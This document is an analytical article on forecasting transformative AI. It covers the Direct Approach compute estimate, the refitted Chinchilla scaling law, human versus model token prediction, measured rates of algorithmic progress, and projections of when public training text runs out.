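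The tournament had no question about the compute requirement, so Hadshar kept Epoch's. The forecasters would probably have rejected it. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2070. When the organizers asked the superforecasters directly, they gave 3.75%, though that question defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.

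Convergence Analysis explained the method as a game in which a judge tries to identify an AI player, and varied the two polled inputs that determine the requirement, the slowdown factor and the required length. Narrowing the slowdown factor from 6.6–433 to 5–100 (10th to 90th percentile) moved the median from 2033 to 2039. A slowdown of 2 to 5, which means judges who are nearly ideal, moved it to 2076. Multiplying the required length by ten gave 2057. Changes that moved the median earlier had much less effect, and no setting gave a median before 2025, because the model already assumes that runs of 10^25 FLOP were not enough. Convergence Analysis considered none of these settings wildly implausible.

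### The corrected scaling law

A month before Convergence Analysis published its explanation, a team that included Barnett and Besiroglu found that the scaling law behind the forecast was wrong. The team did not have the original data, so they reconstructed part of it from a chart in the Chinchilla paper. The position of each dot gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered data from 245 training runs and refitted the scaling law to 240 of them.

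The published law had two faults. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponent on training data, β, from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted penalty for limited training data by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped before finding the best values, because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this.

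The original results had shown signs of a problem. The published confidence interval for one exponent ran only from 0.454 to 0.455, and an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The fitted formula also gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with their two other methods. The refitted formula also gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) likewise found that the original advice on balancing model size and data was robust.

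| Constant | Published value | Refitted value | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The correction matters much more to the Direct Approach than to anyone choosing the size of a model. With the refitted constants, the avoidable loss at the best split between size and data is

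avoidable loss ≈ 1,968 × (C/6)^(−0.178) nats per token.

The central case still requires 0.0045 nats per token, because that figure depends only on the judge and the length of the text. Solving for C gives about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, roughly 400 times less than the original 1.1 × 10^35. Undoing the rounding accounts for only a factor of two, and the better fit accounts for the rest. The best model for this much compute has about 2 × 10^15 parameters, half as many as before, and trains on about 2 × 10^16 tokens, about 200 times fewer. Almost all of the reduction is in data, because the penalty for limited training data falls faster in the refitted law as data grows.

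| Required length (tokens) | Slowdown factor | Compute, published constants (FLOP) | Compute, refitted constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | 53 | 1.1 × 10^35 | 2.8 × 10^32 |
| 5,600 (one paper) | 53 | 2.0 × 10^31 | 1.6 × 10^29 |
| 141,714 | 53 | 2.7 × 10^40 | 1.2 × 10^37 |
| 21,000 | 289 | 1.8 × 10^30 | 2.1 × 10^28 |
| 21,000 | 9.85 | 6.7 × 10^39 | 3.6 × 10^36 |
| 21,000 | 1 (ideal judge) | 2.0 × 10^46 | 1.4 × 10^42 |

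Convergence Analysis ran Epoch's original program with both sets of constants to estimate the effect on the forecast. The median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, the median year moved from 2054 to 2044, and the probability of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. This program uses different assumptions from the interactive model and gives much later dates, so only the size of the shift is relevant to that model. Convergence Analysis found the shift worrying because many researchers had relied on the published law and might be expecting slower progress than the data implied.

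The new figure is also uncertain. The standard error of E is nearly seven times the 0.0045 nats that the central case allows. Besiroglu and colleagues also left five of the 245 training runs out of their main fit. The models in those runs had trained on very little text for their size and had unusually high losses. Including them raises β to about 0.45 and lowers the central requirement by a factor of about 30, to around 10^31 FLOP.

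### What the authors and a reviewer made of the result

Barnett and Besiroglu called their estimate highly speculative and offered it mainly to illustrate the method. They noted that the scaling law describes one family of models trained on one dataset and that nobody had yet tested the method empirically. Epoch AI warned that the forecasting model's output was not its authors' considered view. The forecasting model only extrapolates past trends without representing the economic forces behind them, and Epoch AI thought such models can exaggerate the chance of very long timelines.

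When Barnett presented the method in early 2023, he thought it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting transformative AI. He thought the existing models were probably worse, though, and hoped this one could be a better foundation. His own forecast differed from the interactive model's. He centred the compute requirement on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. He expected transformative AI in 20 to 30 years, after allowing for regulation, other delays and the chance that the approach was wrong.

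Sempere found the approach elegant and wondered why earlier reports commissioned by Open Philanthropy had not tried something like it. Besides the doubts about judges and language described earlier, Sempere noted that the scaling law has many adjustable constants. Four of them shape the curve, and E can only be estimated along with them, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence about losses far beyond it. Sempere did not take a firm view on whether the law was overfitted, but expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether it would continue to hold. The discovery a year later that the constants were wrong supports that concern. Both versions of the law describe existing models tolerably well, but their results differ 400-fold at the scale relevant to the forecast. Sempere concluded that the method gives an upper bound that holds only if its assumptions do, and that this is useful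 as one input among several.

### Whether irreducible loss says anything about human ability

Some critics objected that the irreducible loss E has nothing to do with human ability. It is the loss that one type of model, trained in one way on one dataset, would approach with unlimited resources. A different architecture or kind of text could give a different E. The critics also said that people predict tokens much worse than language models do, so it is unclear why a loss near E should indicate human-level reasoning.

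Barnett had made the connection these critics rejected in 2021, when he extended the trend in language models' perplexity to the point where it would match estimates of human perplexity. The Direct Approach replaced that threshold with one based on whether an expert can tell a model's long texts from human ones. The calculation does not use the expert's own skill at predicting tokens. Barnett accepted that limits on how much earlier text a model can use would probably keep E above the entropy of language, but argued that the two should be close for a sufficiently flexible type of model.

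Experiments on human prediction bear on both parts of this dispute, since they provide estimates of the entropy of English and show how people compare with models. In 1951, Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, estimated the entropy from a person's guesses. The subject saw part of a passage and guessed the next character, either one of 26 letters or a space, until the guess was right. Shannon recorded how many guesses each character took. These numbers contain the same information as the passage, because an exact copy of the subject could recover the text by making the same guesses and stopping at the recorded number each time. If q_i is the share of characters that took i guesses, the entropy per character lies between two bounds:

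Σ i(q_i − q_{i+1}) log i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ q_i log q_i.

The upper bound holds for any guesser, and Shannon judged from rough calculations that the lower bound held for human guesses too, although it strictly requires a perfect guesser. He used 100 samples from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. The results put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

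Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, report that Shannon's only subject was his wife. They also describe a different design that Cover and King used in 1978. Participants bet on the next character by dividing their stake among all 27 possibilities, which showed how probable they thought each one was. If the money placed on the correct character is multiplied by 27, a bettor with an average surprise of 1.3 bits multiplies their total by about 11 with each character, and better prediction makes it grow faster. Twelve people who bet on the Jefferson biography had average surprises from 1.29 to 1.90 bits. Two others, who bet on longer passages from a psychology book, averaged 1.26 and 1.30 bits.

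Ren and colleagues repeated Shannon's guessing game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41 bits, with 69 preceding characters. They extended the trend to unlimited context and estimated the entropy at 1.22 bits. They preferred human subjects because estimates from a language model depend on how good the model is, but human estimates also depend on the guesser's skill. An unskilled guesser makes the text look less predictable than it is. Ren and colleagues cite a language model that had already reached 1.08 bits.

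These results are roughly compatible with the scaling law. A token is about three quarters of an English word, or four characters including the space, so the published E of 1.69 nats per token is about 0.6 bits per character, and the refitted E is slightly more. Both are near the bottom of Shannon's range. But that range is about 2 nats per token wide, more than 400 times the gap that the central case of the Direct Approach allows. Experiments with people are therefore too imprecise to test whether E is close enough to the entropy for the method to work.

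It is clearer that models predict the next token better than people do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed each next token in random passages of web text. They got 29% of 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same dataset, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference, as the seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, so some of it may come from people's unfamiliarity with tokens.

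Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment to estimate human perplexity, because a single best guess gives little information about the other probabilities in a prediction. They showed 54 people passages with two possible next tokens, the real one and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and asked how likely each was. From 1,640 comparisons, they estimated the probability that people would give to the real token. People's estimated perplexity was worse than the small GPT-2's. This result is less certain because the experiment used only 120 passages, penalized anyone who was bad at expressing confidence as a percentage, and had scoring that some participants found confusing.

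Shlegeris and colleagues also examined an earlier claim that people had a perplexity of about 12, well below GPT-3's 20.5. The estimate came from a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of some weak language models, then extended it far beyond the data to estimate the perplexity of a human writer. A forecast that used 12 as the human level would therefore have relied on an extrapolation rather than a measurement.

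So models that could barely write a coherent page were already better than people at predicting tokens. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may have this advantage partly because they store more general knowledge than people do, and adds that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible way to continue a text, while a predictor has to give the right probability to every possible continuation. The critics are therefore right that human-level loss would be a poor milestone. For the Direct Approach, the finding mainly suggests that a model may use much of its compute to learn details that don't affect the quality of its work. The true compute requirement could then be far below the bound.

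The objection about datasets is harder to answer. The scaling law describes internet text, but the forecast applies it to scientific papers. If a developer adds web text that has little to do with science, the average loss could fall without the model getting better at research. Barnett agreed that he had no scaling data for scientific work and hoped someone would collect it. Critics also pointed out that important papers go beyond everything written before them, and that most research requires experiments. Barnett replied that language models already produced some new work, such as poems, and that the method was meant to predict when a model could reason reliably over long stretches of text. He conceded that such a model might not transform science immediately.

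### An upper bound used as a best guess

Barnett and Besiroglu presented their figure as an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI, but the first date forecasts used it as the actual requirement. One critic thought this requirement was far too high because developers would probably switch to more efficient training methods than imitation. The critic guessed that about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute might be enough.

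Epoch AI responded in July 2023 by adding its 5/7 adjustment to the interactive model. Barnett also said that he had never used the original distribution as his own forecast, and that his estimate of 10^32 FLOP already took into account that the distribution was an upper bound. Neither correction is based on a measurement. The following table shows how much the adjustment matters, using the same simplified projection as before.

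| Requirement | Compute (FLOP) | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Published constants, full upper bound | 1.1 × 10^35 | 2036 |
| Published constants, with adjustment | about 10^32 | 2030 |
| Refitted constants, full upper bound | 2.8 × 10^32 | 2031 |
| Refitted constants, with adjustment | about 2 × 10^30 | 2028 |

Choosing 5/7 brings the date forward by six years with the published constants, but it matters less with the refitted ones, because developers then reach the full bound before spending levels off.

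The adjustment also assumes that the true requirement can only be lower than the calculated one. It could be higher if E is above the entropy of text, or if experts overlook faults that affect the quality of the work.

### How long a text transformative work requires

Barnett and Besiroglu thought that the required length might be an even larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law, and said that for many tasks there is little besides intuition to base an estimate on. The longest length in the polled range is 45 times the shortest, which changes the compute estimate by eleven orders of magnitude with the published constants and nine with the refitted ones.

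Epoch's reference point, the scientific paper, may also measure the wrong thing. A paper records the outcome of months of reading, failed attempts and discussion, but omits most of that work. One reader of the proposal gave the example of an equation that describes some part of nature. It may take only a few tokens to write down, but finding it requires keeping many things in mind at once. If a model instead had to sustain human-like work over a million tokens of notes and drafts, the central requirement would rise to about 7 × 10^41 FLOP even with the refitted constants, far beyond anything in the projections. Barnett responded by using a wide range of lengths, which accounts for uncertainty about the right length but not for the possibility that the length of the finished text is a poor measure of how hard the work is.

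Barnett and Besiroglu proposed testing the idea on games. A researcher would choose a required length for tic-tac-toe, chess or Go, use the method to calculate how much compute would be enough for human-level play, and compare that with the compute developers had needed. Repeating this for many tasks might show how the right length depends on the task. Extending the results to research would still be a large step because games, unlike research, have a natural unit, the move, and a clear result.

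## Algorithmic progress measured at equal loss

Developers now need much less compute to reach a given loss than they did a few years ago, because they have found better network designs, training procedures and training text. Forecasters call this algorithmic progress, and they need to know its pace because it adds to the growth in computing power. The Direct Approach's date forecast, for example, multiplied projected compute by an assumed yearly gain from algorithmic progress.

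To separate better methods from bigger computers, researchers hold the loss constant. If a certain loss took 10^24 FLOP one year and a third of that the next, methods became three times as efficient, however much developers spent. Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain since a reference year.

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The table assumes that rate, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency and a first training run of 10^25 FLOP. The last column uses the refitted scaling law, in which avoidable loss falls as C^(−0.178).

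| Year | Physical compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gain | Effective compute (FLOP) | Compute needed to match the year-0 loss (FLOP) | Avoidable loss of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 1 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 62% |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 9 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 38% |

Without better methods, the largest model in year 2 would still have 56% of the original avoidable loss.

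### The estimate from published models

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed results published between 2012 and 2023. They collected more than 400 models tested on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, three standard collections of English text. About 231 of these had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training data size that the analysis needed. The main analysis used at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

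Ho and colleagues then added time to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. In their version, each parameter and each training token counts for more as methods improve:

N_eff = N e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D e^(b(Y − Y₀)),

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β.

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is the reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. Because compute is about 6ND, the two rates add, and effective compute doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years even if physical compute stays the same. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, compute efficiency would double every 8 months.

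They compared about 90 variants of this formula by fitting each to all the models but one and predicting that model's loss. Their preferred variant had separate values of A and B for each test collection but the same exponents and rates of improvement for all three. It omitted E because the data were too noisy to estimate it precisely.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8× a year. The uncertainty differs between versions of the paper. The March 2024 preprint gave a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months, while the final abstract gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. In the body of the final paper, the preferred variant has a median of 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3), and all variants pooled have a median of 7.5 months (95% interval 1.7 to 22.5), though one chart labels these two medians the other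 way round. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still quotes a narrower range than the final abstract, 4.5 to 14.3 months, with an estimate of 8.4.

An interval of 2 to 22 months for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency implies a yearly gain of between 1.5× and 64×. Over five years, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 8 at the low end and about a billion at the high end. Ho and colleagues themselves doubted the fastest rates.

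At the pooled rate, better methods contributed a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute, counted in orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues also estimated how much scale and algorithms each contributed to the fall in loss between pairs of models, averaging over the different orders in which the improvements could have arrived. Scale accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. Better use of data explained about 22% of the improvement from a 2012 network to Gopher, but only 13% from a 2018 transformer to Gopher. Ho and colleagues saw no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress, so they think the share fell because developers scaled up compute faster.

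The transformer, the network design used by nearly all language models since 2017, was a large part of the algorithmic gain. Ho and colleagues estimate that at 10^25 FLOP, it reduced loss as much as using 9.6 times the compute would have (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), which equals nearly two years of average algorithmic progress.

### Why the estimate is uncertain

The old results are sparse, especially before 2017. Research groups also split text into tokens and prepared test collections differently, and later groups may have chosen more favourable procedures. The 22,000-fold saving comes from compounding an average rate over nine years, and no pair of models in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000-fold.

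Newer models also tend to be larger, so it is hard to separate the effects of time and scale. Suppose the avoidable loss of leading models falls by 35% a year while their compute grows fourfold. With the refitted exponent of 0.178, effective compute must have grown 11-fold, so methods became 2.8 times as efficient. With the originally published exponent of 0.154, effective compute must have grown 16-fold, so methods became 4.1 times as efficient. A small change in the exponent therefore makes a large difference to the estimated rate of progress. Large models built with old methods would make it possible to separate the two effects, but very few were trained.

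The formula also assumes that all models published on the same date use equally good methods. Ho later conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is clearly false, since some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. The economist Parker Whitfill had argued that the assumption could bias the growth estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Whitfill also found a bug in the program, but fixing it barely changed the numbers.

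Finally, the formula assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried variants in which the exponents of the scaling law changed over time, so that newer methods could gain more from scale. These predicted the omitted models almost as well as the preferred variant, so the historical data do not rule them out.

### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments can test this assumption directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9.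 Multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7, so the innovations partly duplicate one another. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes the team did not test, the total reduction at this scale stayed below a factor of 100.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens.

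Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed for equal loss by a factor of 352, Chinchilla's balance between parameters and data reduces it by 3.7, and everything else reduces it by 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

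They put the remaining gap to Ho and colleagues' 22,000× at a factor of 6.5, but the 22,000× covers only the nine years from 2014. If compute requirements halved every 8 months for eleven years, they would fall by a factor of 93,000, and the gap would be a factor of about 28.

If most of the gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of developers who train mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The developers invent nothing new, but increase their compute at the historical rate of 4.1× a year. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

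These numbers involve a long extrapolation, because the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the scale in question. An earlier version of the calculation gave more than 20,000× at 10^23 FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales, but suggests that researchers may have looked for methods suited to large scales because compute was growing. With a fixed compute budget, they might have found methods that save more at that budget. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether the benefit of extra compute on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had changed since 2022–23. The estimated changes were all positive,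 as they would be if newer methods gained more from scale, but none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, because their largest effect came from a switch that developers had already made by 2022–23.

### The NanoGPT speedrun and the role of data

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, running since 2024, to train a small model to a set loss as fast as possible. Contestants must reach 3.28 nats on a fixed collection of web text using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model can use at most about 124 million parameters for each token, and every record comes with its code and training curve.

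*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of Gundlach's team, estimates from these records that efficiency improved by about 1.6× a year. This estimate spreads a total gain of roughly 30× over the seven years since GPT-2, assuming that the contest is a fair proxy for progress over that whole period. Over the contest's roughly two years, the same gain would be more than 5× a year. Nearly all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations, while faster software contributed only about 10%.

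The contest fixes the training text, so it doesn't measure gains from better data. Adding a rough allowance for data raises the total to about 300×, or 2.2× a year. But some winning tricks may work only for this task or model size. Progress also depends on effort, not just time. The evaluation group METR (2026) estimated that a further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If that cost stayed constant, halving the training time again would take about 70 such steps and $170,000.

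Data may contribute more to pretraining progress than model design does. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven model recipes with seven public text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different training texts are not comparable, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han call the two gains mostly independent, but multiplying them gives 44×, while their joint estimate of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15× over six years. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too.

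### Faster rates at equal capability

Studies that compare models at equal benchmark scores instead of equal loss tend to find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score falls about 5× a year, using the LLaMA models to measure the effect of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the training run that reaches each score with the least compute.

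| Source | What is held equal | Yearly saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy benchmarks, small models | 1.57× |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Loss of 3.28 nats, small models | 1.6× (2.2× with better data) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on three text collections | 2.8× (1.5× to 64×) |
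| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scale | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| MIRI | Score on a combined index | 60× |

Part of the difference is real, because post-training can raise a score without lowering the pretraining loss. Part of it may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the large model's contribution looks like a gain in efficiency. Rates based on a few models can also be unrealistic. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that is a 240-million-fold gain. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

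### Why falling prices are a different measure

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026), Roodman and Bye reported that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, a 75% score cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. Costs fell by 7–10× a year on the games and 16–19× on mathematics. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75× a year, and slowed to 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

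Algorithmic progress at equal loss concerns the compute needed to train a model, not the price of running it. The price customers pay can fall even when training to the same loss takes more compute. By the refitted scaling law, a developer can match Chinchilla's loss with a model half the size by training it on 2.6 times as much text. The smaller model costs about half as much to run per token, but training it takes 30% more compute.

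Prices also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, found that prices at equal benchmark scores fell 5–10× a year. It then restricted the analysis to open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with the estimate of Ho and colleagues. The agreement may be partly luck, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the price-based figure comes from two benchmarks and a small set of open models over a short period.

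The result also depends on which price is measured. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted index from the posted prices of 3,208 models. The index fell by about 52% a year, or roughly twofold, which is far less than 13-fold. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, use many more tokens.

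### How much the rate moves a forecast

The table below shows the simplified projection used earlier for the Direct Approach, with only the yearly gain in efficiency changed. Physical compute grows 4.8× a year until spending levels off in about 2030, and 1.6× a year after that. The two requirements are the central estimates from the refitted and originally published versions of the scaling law.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Year reaching 2.8 × 10^32 FLOP | Year reaching 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP |
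|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 2032 | 2038 |
| 1.8× (as before) | 2031 | 2036 |
| 2.1× | 2030 | 2035 |
| 3× | 2029 | 2032 |
| 10× | 2027 | 2029 |

The rate matters more for the higher requirement, because most of the difference builds up after spending levels off and efficiency becomes the main source of growth. The last row also mixes two measures, because Ho's 10× describes capability after post-training, while the Direct Approach requires a certain pretraining loss and should therefore only use a rate measured at equal loss. Other forecasts also depend on this rate. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI originally had a median of around 2050, which according to Epoch AI may have been more than a decade too late because the forecast underestimated algorithmic progress.

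In all these rows, efficiency is assumed to keep improving at the same pace when compute growth slows. If gains depend on scale, they will slow too. A 63% yearly gain alongside 4.1× growth in compute would mean that efficiency rises roughly as compute to the power 0.35. In this projection, efficiency would improve by about 1.7× a year until 2030 and by only 1.2× a year afterwards. Effective compute would reach the higher requirement in about 2041, instead of 2037 if the initial pace continued.

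## Forecasts of when training text runs out

Extending the scaling law to much larger training runs also means assuming that developers will find much more text. With the refitted constants, the best model for the Direct Approach's central requirement would train on about 2 × 10^16 tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text, roughly a seventieth of that amount.

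The amount of training text, D, enters the scaling law only through the term B/D^β. If D stops growing, this term stops shrinking, and more compute can reduce only the model-size term, A/N^α. The table shows the effect of a limit of 300 trillion tokens, using the refitted constants. The compute-optimal model uses all of this text at 4 × 10^28 FLOP, and beyond that the developer can only make the model larger.

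| Compute (FLOP) | Avoidable loss with unlimited text (nats per token) | Avoidable loss with 300 trillion tokens | Gain from the extra compute, as a multiple of compute with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^28 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 1× |
| 4 × 10^29 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 6.5× |
| 4 × 10^30 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 19× |
| 4 × 10^31 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 34× |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.011 | 57× |

A thousandfold increase in compute therefore achieves only as much as a 34-fold increase would with unlimited text. The avoidable loss never falls below about 0.011 nats per token, but the central case of the Direct Approach requires 0.0045. A judge 53 times slower than an ideal one would recognize text from even an infinitely large model after about 9,000 tokens, less than half the required 21,000.

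### The 2022 forecast

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected the growth of training sets and of the stock of text, and calculated when training sets would be as large as the stock. The largest training sets then contained about 2 trillion words and had been growing by more than 50% a year. One projection of training set size extended that trend. The other was based on expected compute, because the compute-optimal amount of text grows with the square root of compute.

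"Will we run out of data?" (2022) combined five rough methods, such as multiplying the number of internet users by the amount each one writes, to estimate that there were between 70 trillion and 70 quadrillion words of text of any quality. For high-quality text, the paper started from the datasets developers already used, which were about half selected web pages and half books, scientific papers, code and news. It counted the available digitized books, papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30–50% of a high-quality collection. This gave an estimate of about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

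| Stock | Year used up, from past growth (90% interval) | Year used up, from expected compute (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| All text | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |

These dates assumed that current trends would continue and that nobody would find much better ways to use data. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) called those assumptions unrealistic in *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary of the work. In a poll, Epoch AI staff estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

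### The 2024 revision

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024) moved the expected date to 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Its new estimate of the usable stock was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The new estimate began with the number of web pages in Google's index. The team chose 100 words, measured how often each appeared in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reported for it. For example, if one page in a thousand contains a word and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages, which was also the median of the team's estimates. They then adjusted for the share of text good enough for training and for its possible reuse.

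Two findings explain most of the change from 2022. The first version assumed that about half of high-quality text must come from curated sources such as books and papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated text, which increased the estimated stock fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues also found in 2023 that a model could train on the same text several times with little loss of quality, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

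Training sets were also growing faster, at about 2.4× a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in the stock adds only about four years, which is how far the forecast moved. Private sources add little time for the same reason. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that posts on closed platforms and private messages could raise the total to 3 quadrillion tokens but would delay the date by only about a year and a half. Using them would also violate people's privacy, and no single company holds them all.

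The date also depends on how developers use the text. Many "overtrain" their models, using more text per parameter than is compute-optimal. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters, about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock by 2027 if they overtrained fivefold, and by 2025 if they overtrained 100-fold. Developers could instead train ever larger models on a fixed amount of text, which the team estimated would allow three to six more years of slowing progress before a plateau. The team expected developers to find other ways around the shortage, including synthetic text and more efficient use of data.

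### How the forecasts look in 2026

The 2022 forecast was wrong about high-quality text running out, but roughly right about how fast training sets would grow. It estimated the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, and the top of its range was about 21 trillion tokens. Llama 3's training set exceeded the 11 trillion estimate in 2024, the predicted year. Developers then kept finding useful text, and pretraining loss was still falling in 2026. Kili Technology, a data company, gives 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's V3 model, and DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion for V4, released in April 2026. The forecast underestimated the supply because it defined high-quality text by the sources that developers used at the time.

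It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast. V4's training set is about a ninth of the estimated stock. If training sets grow from there at 2.4× a year, they will match the stock in late 2028. But V4 used only about twice as much text as Llama 3 had two years earlier, and at that pace training sets would match the stock in early 2032. The leading American developers don't publish the size of their training sets, which may be larger than V4's.

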